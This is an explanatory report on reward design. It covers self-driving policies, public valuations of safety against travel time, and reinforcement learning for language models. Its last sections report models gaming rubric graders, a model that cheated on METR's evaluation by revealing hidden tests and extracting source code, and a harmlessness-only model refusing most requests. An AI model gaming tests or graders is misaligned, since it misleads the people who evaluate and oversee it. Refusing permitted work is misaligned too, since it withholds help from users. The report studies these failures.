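L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ E[D_KL(τ(·|o) ‖ π_θ(·|o))]

L_PPO is the usual loss of the learning algorithm PPO, which pushes the policy towards higher reward. τ is the anchor, π_θ is the policy with parameters θ, and o is the agent's observation. E is the average over situations the policy itself reaches, including ones that no human driver recorded. λ sets the strength of the penalty, so the designer still has one weight to choose.

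D_KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

D_KL(τ ‖ π) = Σ τ(a) log[τ(a)/π(a)]

The sum covers all the actions. Suppose the anchor brakes at a junction with probability 0.8 and accelerates with probability 0.2. The divergence is 0 if the policy does the same, about 0.19 if it brakes half the time, and about 1.36 if it brakes one time in ten. Small departures from human habits are penalized only slightly, so the policy can still make them where they earn more reward.

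The researchers tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes, in which one car followed the policy and everyone else repeated their recorded movements. A collision counted as at-fault if the policy's car caused it.

| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
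| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Anchoring the policy to half an hour of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. But the cars left the road more than twice as often, so the share of scenes they completed safely hardly changed. The remaining collisions were milder. With the anchor, 2.0% involved a change of speed of more than 15 mph, compared with 23.3% without it. The risk of serious injury rises substantially above that level.

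The anchor also made the cars hurry less. They finished a scene in an average of 38 steps (3.8 seconds) without it and 64 steps (6.4 seconds) with it. The researchers attribute the hurry to discounting and point out that human drivers want to arrive on time, not as soon as physically possible. The anchored cars also kept larger gaps and yielded more at junctions, although the reward had no term for either.

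An imitation model trained on the same 30 minutes of human recordings, without self-play, caused collisions in 12.5% of scenes. Trained on 52 days of recordings, it still caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes, more than twice the rate of the self-play policy anchored to 30 minutes of recordings.

### SPACeR and TerraZero

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger anchor for self-play, a traffic model trained on Waymo's full set of recordings. At every step, it adds to the agent's reward the logarithm of the probability that this reference model gives to the chosen action. Before weighting, an action that the model would take half the time lowers the reward by 0.69, and one it would take 1% of the time lowers it by 4.6. The agent therefore gets feedback on every action without waiting for the end of the scene.

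SPACeR also has a KL penalty, but it measures the divergence in the other direction, from the policy to the reference. If human drivers at a narrow gap wait half the time and go half the time, a policy that always waits receives a penalty of only 0.69 under SPACeR. Under the version that Cornelisse and colleagues use, the penalty grows without limit as the policy's probability of going approaches zero. SPACeR's penalty therefore lets a policy reproduce just one of the things human drivers do, while the other version pushes it to reproduce them all.

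*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) goes back to the first remedy. The system comes from Applied Intuition, the company behind SPACeR, and uses real maps but no recorded driving. Its reward follows Gigaflow's, with weights that vary between agents and that each agent can observe. The simulator adds scripted jaywalkers, crashed cars, roadworks and several kinds of rule-based driver, partly to stop the policy from learning habits that work only among copies of itself. The policies also drove on the left where the map called for it, because the lanes show which side to use.

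TerraZero scored 94.19 on a standard nuPlan test, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.8. It also led on a set of rarer and harder scenes, scoring 70.87 against 63.66 for the best earlier planner. Wu and colleagues adjusted the policy's weights for each benchmark without retraining it.

They also compared TerraZero with SPACeR on a Waymo test of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. These are the results for vehicles. The last column gives the average distance from the recorded path in the closest of several attempts.

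| Policy | Human driving used | Realism | Collision rate | Off-road rate | Distance from path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | None | 0.710 | 3.8% | 5.3% | 12.7 m |
| SPACeR | Through the reference model | 0.741 | 3.6% | 5.6% | 4.1 m |
| TerraZero | None | 0.740 | 0.6% | 3.7% | 6.1 m |

SPACeR's reference model made the traffic more realistic but barely changed how often it crashed. TerraZero matched SPACeR's realism with far fewer collisions. For pedestrians and cyclists, however, SPACeR was clearly more realistic, scoring 0.729 against TerraZero's 0.688, perhaps because lanes and traffic rules affect how people walk less than how they drive.

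### More reward terms or a little human data

Comparing SPACeR with TerraZero does not isolate the effect of the reward, because TerraZero also trained on 32 GPUs rather than one and was the only one of the two to use scripted road users and random starting positions. The comparison does show that a system can produce fairly human-like traffic without recorded driving if its designers put enough work into the reward and the simulator.

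Researchers disagree about how much work it takes to design the reward. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call theirs minimalistic, while Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms and describe such engineering as laborious and brittle. Both are partly right. Because the weights are drawn at random during training, the designer does not have to find one correct value for each, but still has to choose the terms, the ranges and the final settings. The designer also has to know which conventions matter and how to write a check for each. The Tartu team knew that yielding mattered but had no general way to check for it.

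Human data is most useful for these unwritten conventions. Only half an hour of it changed following distances and yielding without anyone defining them. However, an operator cannot strengthen the anchor for red lights alone, as they could with a reward weight. Waymo's recordings come from a few US cities, so a car in Tartu would probably need local ones. Cornelisse and colleagues don't know how sensitive the result is to the quality of the anchor.

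The two methods can be combined, as Sisask and colleagues suggest. It would make sense to use reward terms for rules that a program can check, such as stopping at a red light, and human data for the rest. The policy would still learn mostly from the reward for safe arrival.

### Recorded drivers do not react

All of these results come from simulation, and most of the policies received the positions of other road users directly instead of finding them in camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that policies trained by self-play in simulation drove robustly from real-world observations after a light adaptation of their perception. This is progress on perception, but it doesn't show how human drivers would respond to such a car.

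That question can't be answered with replayed traffic either. Recorded drivers keep going even if the policy's car has stopped in front of them, which is why the researchers separate at-fault collisions from the rest. They also never brake to let the policy's car in, or hesitate because it is behaving strangely. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some agents directly against the recordings, and these caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of scenes, fewer than the anchored policies. But when copies of these agents drove together, they collided in 0.8–1.2% of scenes, compared with 0.2% or fewer for copies of the policies anchored to at least 30 minutes of driving. A low collision rate against recordings can therefore be partly due to training with traffic that never reacts.

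The scenes also last only nine seconds, which is long enough to show whether a car forces its way through a gap but too short to include a long wait at a junction, where an impatient driver becomes more tempted to take a risk. The anchored policy causes a collision in 0.6% of scenes, or about once every 25 minutes of test driving. On the 200 hardest scenes, its collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

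## Trading safety against travel time on public roads

Governments were trading safety against travel time long before anyone wrote a reward for a driving program. They do so whenever they set a speed limit or decide whether to build a bridge over a railway line, and some publish the monetary values they assign to safety and travel time.

### The official price of a life and an hour

The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) values safety using the *value of a statistical life*, which is based on what people will give up for small reductions in risk. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $137 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent, on average, one death. USDOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date, gives this value for 2024 and $14.2 million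 for 2025. The value for 2012 was $9.1 million, and it has risen since then only because of changes in prices and incomes.

USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis*, a 2026 presentation for applicants for road and freight grants, uses the 2024 figure for a life and values an hour of a traveller's time at $21.80. Dividing the first by the second gives about 628,000 hours, or 72 years, per life. A safety measure that prevents one death is therefore worth the delay it causes if travellers lose less time than that in total. The ratio depends on the kind of trip. A comparison of state and federal values by Caltrans, California's transport department, lists a federal value of $28.20 an hour for personal trips between cities, which implies about 486,000 hours per life.

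The presentation gives the example of an imaginary level crossing where trains delay 1,000 cars a day by two minutes each and have killed seven people in ten years. With 1.52 people per car, a bridge would save time worth $403,155 a year. Preventing the deaths would be worth $9.59 million a year, almost 24 times as much.

At these prices, saving one person one second is worth about 0.6 cents, the same as avoiding a 1 in 2.3 billion risk of death. Under the cautious setting of Gigaflow's policy, saving a second justifies a 1 in 1,500 risk of a crash, by the estimate in the previous section. Most crashes aren't fatal, but even if only one in a thousand were, that setting would allow about 1,500 times the official risk of death.

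### What states accepted when they raised speed limits

Economists have tried to infer how much governments will pay to save a life from their decisions as well as their official values. In 1987, the US government allowed states to raise the limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 mph. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life*, estimated that the higher limit raised average speeds by 2.5 mph, or about 4%, and fatality rates by about 35%. Ashenfelter told The Daily Princetonian (2002) that the totals were 45 million hours saved and 360 lives lost, which is 125,000 hours saved per life lost.

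At the average hourly wage, those hours were worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars. If a state knew the consequences and still raised its limit, it must have valued a life at no more than that. This upper bound has a sampling error of about a third. Under the current federal ratio, a life is worth five times as many hours, so USDOT's present values would not justify the trade these states made.

Driving 20 miles at 65 mph instead of 60 saves about a minute and a half. That time is worth 56 cents, which justifies an added risk of death of about 1 in 25 million. US roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so the risk on this trip could rise by about 17% before the saving stopped being worthwhile. If deaths rose with speed as steeply as Ashenfelter and Greenstone found, the risk would rise by about 80%.

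In *Do We Need Speed Limits on Freeways?* (2011), the economist Arthur van Benthem objected that, for the 1987 estimates, Ashenfelter and Greenstone had compared states with different driving conditions, such as New Jersey and Iowa, without controlling for differences like weather. A bad winter in the Midwest could then look like an effect of the speed limit. Van Benthem instead compared similar highways within California, Oregon and Washington.

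The published version, *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?* (2015), estimates that raising a limit by 10 mph increased actual speeds by 3 to 4 mph and fatal accidents by 34% to 60%. It also counts costs that the earlier study left out, including injuries, fuel and air pollution, and finds that the total costs to society were two to seven times the benefits. Yet many drivers gained from going faster, because other people bore much of the cost. Speeding up was worthwhile for the driver at any value of life up to $6.0 million, but for society only if a life was worth less than $0.9 million to $2.0 million.

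### Should anyone set such a price?

One objection is that no number of small conveniences should outweigh a death. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped under equipment at a television station and suffering painful shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon argued that the station should rescue him however many million people were watching, because no single viewer loses anything comparable to what he suffers. Using a price per life, by contrast, means adding up small losses like the viewers'.

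Another objection is that a driver who gains a minute may kill a pedestrian who gains nothing and never agreed to the risk. People also disagree about whether every life should have the same monetary value. In 2023, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed valuing children's lives at twice the adult figure. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi's objection that the proposal had "no sound rationale".

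The usual reply is that countries trade deaths against travel time even when they refuse to state a rate of exchange. A limit of 20 mph on every road would prevent many deaths, and a country that rejects it accepts some deaths in exchange for shorter journeys. When the rate is explicit, people can criticise it and apply it consistently. Speed limits also differ from Scanlon's case, because nobody knows in advance who will die and most people who face the added risk also save time.

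This reply shows that a trade-off exists, but it doesn't justify giving up any particular amount of safety for faster travel. A state legislature may have misjudged the risk or followed public opinion, so its speed limit may imply a trade-off that nobody would defend. Sweden's parliament took a different approach in 1997 with *Vision Zero*, which holds that no one should be killed or seriously injured on the roads. Swedish cars still travel fast on motorways, where barriers separate opposing traffic, but slowly where they might hit pedestrians. The policy resembles the constraints in the theory section, although Sweden has not reached zero deaths and still has to choose which roads to improve first.

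### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an automated Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night, outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a detailed record of what the system did.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the system classified her | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
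| 5.2 | 44.6 | An unknown, stationary object | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | About 45 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | A bicycle, not in the car's path | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | A bicycle in the car's path | Alarm, and the start of a gradual slowdown |

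(The car had already begun to slow for a planned right turn.)

Each time the system changed its classification of the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore kept treating her as stationary or as moving along the next lane, although she was steadily crossing the road.

Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. When the system detected one, it held back the brakes for one second, or until the human operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay out of concern that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

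Needless hard braking is a real danger, since another car may run into the back. A simple rule for balancing the two errors is to brake when

q × H > (1 − q) × F

where q is the probability that the hazard is real, H is the harm that braking would prevent, and F is the cost of a needless emergency stop. If H is 10,000 times F, the car should brake whenever q exceeds about 1 in 10,000. Waiting can give a better estimate of q, but a car at 43 mph covers 19 metres in a second, so waiting also reduces the harm that braking can still prevent.

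After the delay, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even if braking harder would have made the crash less severe. By the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have reduced the impact speed from 39 to roughly 17 mph, ignoring the time the brakes take to respond. But under Uber's smoothness limit, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach that deceleration and had only 1.2 seconds before impact. Removing only the delay would have left the impact speed at about 35 mph.

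The earlier errors in classification and prediction therefore mattered more. At 3.9 seconds before impact the car was 74 metres away, and steady braking at 2.7 m/s² would have stopped it in time. According to Fortune (2019), Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber also changed the system to keep the tracking history and to brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe.

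Uber's design relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but the system gave her no alert when it began to suppress braking. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB also criticised Uber for removing the second operator from its test cars and for rarely monitoring the remaining one. It found that the company's inadequate safety culture contributed to the operator's distraction.

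The delay is clear evidence of a design choice about which errors to risk, but not evidence about reinforcement learning. The NTSB describes thresholds and a fixed emergency procedure that engineers chose, and it mentions no learned reward behind them.

### Tesla's speed profiles

Tesla gives part of the choice to the driver. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system steers, brakes and accelerates while a human remains responsible. According to SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*, the driver's manual offered three profiles, Chill, Standard and Hurry, and let drivers set the percentage by which the car may exceed the speed limit. In October 2025, Tesla added two more. According to Insurance Business' *Tesla under scrutiny as it slips out 'Mad Max' driving mode*, Sloth is the slowest profile, and Mad Max drives faster and changes lanes more often than Hurry.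 Tesla had tested a Mad Max setting in 2018 and withdrawn it after a public outcry, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation*.

The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked Tesla for information about the new profile. Jalopnik called this an investigation, but the agency said in its statement only that it was in contact with the company. It added that the human behind the wheel "is fully responsible for driving the vehicle".

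Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened a formal investigation of FSD in 2.9 million Teslas. Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) reports that the investigation began with 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Tesla released Mad Max after the investigation opened, so these reports cannot show whether the profile is more dangerous. They also don't include the distance driven, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Tesla publishes crash rates for FSD, but they measure the software and a supervising driver together, and drivers choose when to switch FSD on.

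Early versions of Tesla's FSD could save time by rolling through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if the system detected no other road users nearby. In 2022, after meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled almost 54,000 cars to disable the feature, although it knew of no crashes that rolling stops had caused. A weighted sum might well favour a rolling stop at an empty junction, but the law requires a full stop, partly because a driver may be wrong about whether the junction is empty.

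### Waymo's more assertive cars

Robotaxis from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, have no driver to choose a profile. Waymo's early cars had a reputation for being too cautious. Late in 2025, Chris Ludwick, a Waymo product director, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company had made its cars more assertive and needed to do so to expand in busy San Francisco. A hesitant car can also endanger others, for example by stopping where the drivers behind don't expect it.

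At the same time, regulators were examining how Waymo's cars behaved around stopped school buses. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, and the NTSB began its own in January 2026. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because they could drive past stopped school buses, in some cases after slowing down or stopping. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 violations that school year, some after Waymo had tried to fix the problem.

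That month, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA opened another investigation, partly to examine whether the car had been cautious enough for a school's drop-off time. Waymo's comparison doesn't settle that question, because a car can react faster than any human once a child appears and still have been driving too fast for a street where children were likely to appear.

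The best published evidence on Waymo's overall safety is favourable. In a peer-reviewed study, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared its cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles without a human at the wheel, up to January 2025. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. But the study covers the period before the reported change in driving style. The distance is also too short to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths, since human drivers at the US average rate would have caused only about 0.7 deaths over it.

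### What driving style reveals about the reward

None of this shows what reward, if any, produced the behaviour. Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) combined imitation of human driving with reinforcement learning to train a simulated driver, using a simple reward that penalised getting too close to a collision or to the edge of the road. The driver learned everything else, including the pace of normal driving, from imitation. Adding the reward cut safety failures in the hardest scenes by more than 38% compared with imitation alone. This was an experiment, however, and neither Waymo nor Tesla has published the full objective behind the software in its road cars.

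Tesla's profiles resemble the policies with adjustable weights in the previous section and may work the same way. But the descriptions in the manual and release notes also fit profiles that set limits for a conventional planner, or that select examples of slower or faster human driving.

An observer could not infer a single reward function from a car's driving, even knowing that the car uses reinforcement learning. Potential-based shaping gives many reward functions with the same best policy. Changes in behaviour are also ambiguous. Suppose a car enters a gap in traffic only if it estimates the crash risk at less than one in a million, and after an update it starts entering smaller gaps. Its designers may have raised the threshold, which makes the car less safe, or improved its predictions, so that it recognises more gaps as safe under the old threshold. Similarly, a car that moves off beside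 a stopped school bus may put too much weight on time, or it may have failed to recognise the bus's signals.

### Who should set the weights?

Passengers can reasonably choose between gentle and brisk acceleration, which mostly affects them. Their choice is a poor guide to speed, even though they know best how much they value arriving early. Van Benthem's results show that many drivers gain from speeds that harm everyone else more than they benefit the drivers. A survey by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) found a similar conflict. People approved of automated cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people, but preferred to ride in cars that protected the passengers.

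Makers understand the software and decide which options passengers see. They also hear from customers about slow journeys and needless braking far more often than from pedestrians who felt unsafe. Legal responsibility can correct this imbalance only if it falls on the maker. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. In its statement about Mad Max, NHTSA likewise puts full responsibility on the driver, who can choose the profile but cannot find out how much risk it adds.

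Other road users have the strongest reason to care about the crash weight but no control over it, so a public authority has to represent them. Authorities already do this through speed limits, although van Benthem calls these a crude tool because a uniform limit ignores traffic and weather. An automated car could follow a finer rule that puts more weight on harm near a school in the morning than on an empty highway. Regulators would need information to set such a rule. At the time of the Tempe crash, safety reports from companies testing automated cars were voluntary, and Arizona had no process for approving tests on safety grounds. The NTSB recommended making the reports mandatory and requiring companies to apply before testing.

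A reasonable division of responsibility would let passengers choose comfort and pace, have a regulator limit the risk to others, and require the maker to show that every available profile stays within those limits. Regulators could define the limits by outcomes, such as pedestrian injuries per million miles, so that they would apply whether the software maximises a reward, imitates people or follows rules. For profiles too new to have a crash record, makers could publish an estimate of the added risk per minute saved. USDOT's values give a benchmark for that estimate of about a 1 in 38 million added risk of death for each minute one person saves.

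## Language models rewarded for outcomes

Developers first train the language models behind chatbots to imitate people by predicting the next word in enormous collections of text, a stage called *pretraining*. They then apply reinforcement learning, where the policy chooses each next *token* (a word or part of a word) and an episode is usually one complete answer. Some rewards are as simple as the result of a chess game, and others are weighted sums like those in driving.

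### A correct answer as a terminal reward

Maths problems with known answers and programming tasks with tests resemble board games, because a program can check the result without judging the steps that led to it. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one is a terminal reward.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described such training in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The paper's first model, R1-Zero, learned from a reward with two terms of equal weight. The accuracy term came from a program that compared the final answer to a maths problem with the correct one, or ran the model's code against a set of tests. The format term only required the model to put its reasoning between two markers. Neither term depended on the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to grade these tasks, because it had found such graders easy to exploit in large training runs.

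The training algorithm, GRPO, has no value function. For each question the model writes 16 answers, and the algorithm compares them with each other:

advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, like the agents that never reached the key in Montezuma's Revenge.

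Pretraining makes that outcome less common. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the paper, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that the model already solved 15.6% of the problems in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, when this training began. If every attempt had that chance of success, about 93% of groups would contain at least one correct answer.

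By the end of training, R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the AIME problems, well above the average human competitor. It had also learned to check its work. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent in its reasoning, although it was not rewarded for using them. AlphaZero similarly learned to consider king safety without being rewarded for it.

GRPO's formula contains no discount factor, so a correct answer earns the same reward after 500 tokens as after 20,000. R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, and Guo and colleagues say the finished R1 still produces more reasoning than necessary for some simple questions.

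### Reasoning in two languages

R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of its reasoning. Its reward did not depend on which language it used. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to pretraining, which was mainly in these two languages.

For its next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. If a correct answer earns 1, writing a tenth of the reasoning in another language loses 0.1. Doing so increases the expected total reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.

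DeepSeek tested this term on a smaller model that had the same problem. Without the term, the model's language became less consistent as training went on. With it, consistency stayed stable, performance was about the same in maths and slightly worse in programming. DeepSeek accepted the drop in performance because people find the result easier to read. Readability was an objective that the first reward left out, much as many driving rewards leave out comfort.

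DeepSeek also trained R1 on examples of readable reasoning and with rewards for helpfulness and safety. R1 scored 92.3 on Arena-Hard, a test of general requests, compared with 53.6 for R1-Zero. It scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME, at 79.8%, but lower on problems from a Chinese mathematics olympiad, at 78.8% compared with 88.1%. DeepSeek changed too much between the two models for anyone to attribute these differences to the rewards alone.

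### The price of a long answer

Developers who want shorter answers can add a reward for brevity, which works like the penalty for delay in driving. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the example of Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model whose reward included answer length with an explicit weight. It describes balancing several objectives as the default for general-purpose language models and notes that developers have to tune the weights by hand.

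Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026), in *GDPO*, tested the effect of such a weight by training a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on competition maths. Each answer received a reward of 1 if it was correct and a further w if it was no longer than 4,000 tokens. Reducing w from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers over the limit by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only when w fell to 0.25.

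Liu and colleagues explain that brevity is much easier to learn than correctness, so the model maximises brevity first, almost regardless of the weight. In a run with an even smaller model, the brevity reward was close to its maximum after about 100 steps, while correctness had fallen.

The indifference point points to another possible reason. Suppose a long answer to some question is correct 60% of the time and a short one 20% of the time. The long answer earns 0.6 on average and the short one earns 0.2 + w. Of the weights 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, only 0.25 makes the long answer better. With a weight of 1, a short answer that is certainly wrong earns as much as a long one that is certainly right.

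The researchers then changed the reward so that brevity counted only if the answer was correct. In the example, the short answer now earns 0.2 × (1 + w), at most 0.4, so the long one is better at every weight they tried. These are the AIME results with w = 1. GDPO is the team's own training algorithm.

| Reward for brevity | Algorithm | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
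| None (before this training) | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any short answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Only for correct short answers | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Only for correct short answers | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the new reward, lowering the weight also had a more predictable effect, and the share of long answers rose steadily.

The choice of algorithm matters because GRPO adds the rewards before it compares the answers. If one of two answers earns 0 and the other earns 1, the better answer has an advantage of 0.71. Its advantage is still 0.71 if it earns 2 for being both correct and short. GDPO rescales each reward separately before adding them, which doubles the advantage in the second case.

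*MO-GRPO* (2025) reports a related fault: GRPO gives the most weight to whichever reward varies most. For example, if a model is rewarded for correct answers and for short ones, and nearly all its answers are wrong but half are short, the comparison between them depends mostly on length. The weights in a reward formula may therefore differ from the weights that training effectively applies. The paper's remedy, which rescales each reward according to its variance, avoided reward hacking in tests on translation and following instructions.

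### Helpful, harmless or silent

A program cannot check the answers to most chatbot requests. For these requests, developers often train a *reward model*, a neural network fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers, just as the driving rewards were learned from choices between pairs of clips. Many developers train one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and then have to combine the two.

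*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) shows what happens when one of them is missing. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, in several ways and scored its answers with the two reward models.

| Training | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 39% |
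| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99% |
| Helpfulness, with a limit on harm | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68% |
| The researchers' method (GAPO) | 7.48 | 7.92 | 84% |

The model trained only on harmlessness refused most requests. The constrained model made almost no progress on harmlessness. Li and colleagues suspect that it was close to meeting the limit from the start, so the algorithm soon reduced the weight on harm. Under a limit, a model earns no extra reward for doing better than required, as with the pass marks in test-driven reinforcement learning.

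GAPO computes the change each objective would make to the network, rescales the two changes, and looks for a combined step that improves both objectives. The researchers also compared a version with adjustable weights against an ordinary weighted sum, with helpfulness weighted at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. Their method usually did better at 0.4 and 0.6, while the weighted sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. The same reward models were used for training and scoring, so the scores could not reveal faults in those models. On about 200 prompts, the language model GPT-4o separately rated GAPO's answers highly on both objectives.

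In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an unsafe answer earns zero reward, however helpful it is, and a safe but unhelpful answer, such as a bare refusal, earns little. This reward resembles the product of speed and safety in the theory section, rather than a weighted sum. A model can still earn a high reward on a dangerous request by offering a safe alternative, which counts as indirect help.

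Training on a reward model can raise the reward while making the language model worse by other measures. When DeepSeek trained a model on its helpfulness reward, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a similar result from a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, in which training on a learned reward model beyond a certain point lowered the score from a better reward model.

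### Grading by rubric

A newer method gives a language model a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for a particular question, and has it act as the grader. If the criteria carry 5, 3 and 2 points and an answer meets the first and the last, the reward is 7/10. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the grader's score as the sum of three parts:

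score = true quality + bias + random error

A grader's bias can include favoring answers that are long, flattering, or full of praise for their own quality. Reward hacking occurs when training raises scores by exploiting this bias instead of improving the answers.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on thousands of medical and scientific questions. In each field, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies applied the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the training grader for which all three panel models rejected the credit.

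| Measure | Field | Weak grader | Stronger grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | Medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| | Science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credit the panel rejected | Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| | Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Change in overall quality, judged without a rubric (7-point scale) | Medicine | −2.26 | −0.95 |
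| | Science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

The weak grader often accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, or that mentioned the right topic without making the required point. Its errors became more common because training favoured the answers that caused them. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many errors, of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions.

The last two rows of the table show a different problem: overall quality fell even with the stronger grader. In the medical run with that grader, a panel of three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

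Mahmoud and colleagues think the content of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of the points were for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% were for being correct or leaving something out. An extra paragraph could therefore earn points but rarely lose any. The driving rewards in the audit were similarly unbalanced, with plentiful points for progress and small penalties for crashes. The evidence for the rubric explanation is only a correlation, and the researchers had the resources for just one training run per setting. The judges were also language models and may share some of the graders' faults.

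### Cheating on tests

Programming tests are more objective than rubrics, but passing them is only a proxy for doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to estimate the model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs to do software tasks that the model completes half the time.

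METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model's early submissions contained code to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The time-horizon estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts.

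| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR's tests are reliable. A training reward based on the same tests, with no way to detect cheating, would reinforce the runs in the last row.

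These results come from an evaluation, so they don't show which rewards, if any, taught the model to cheat. METR's confidentiality agreement also required OpenAI's approval before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

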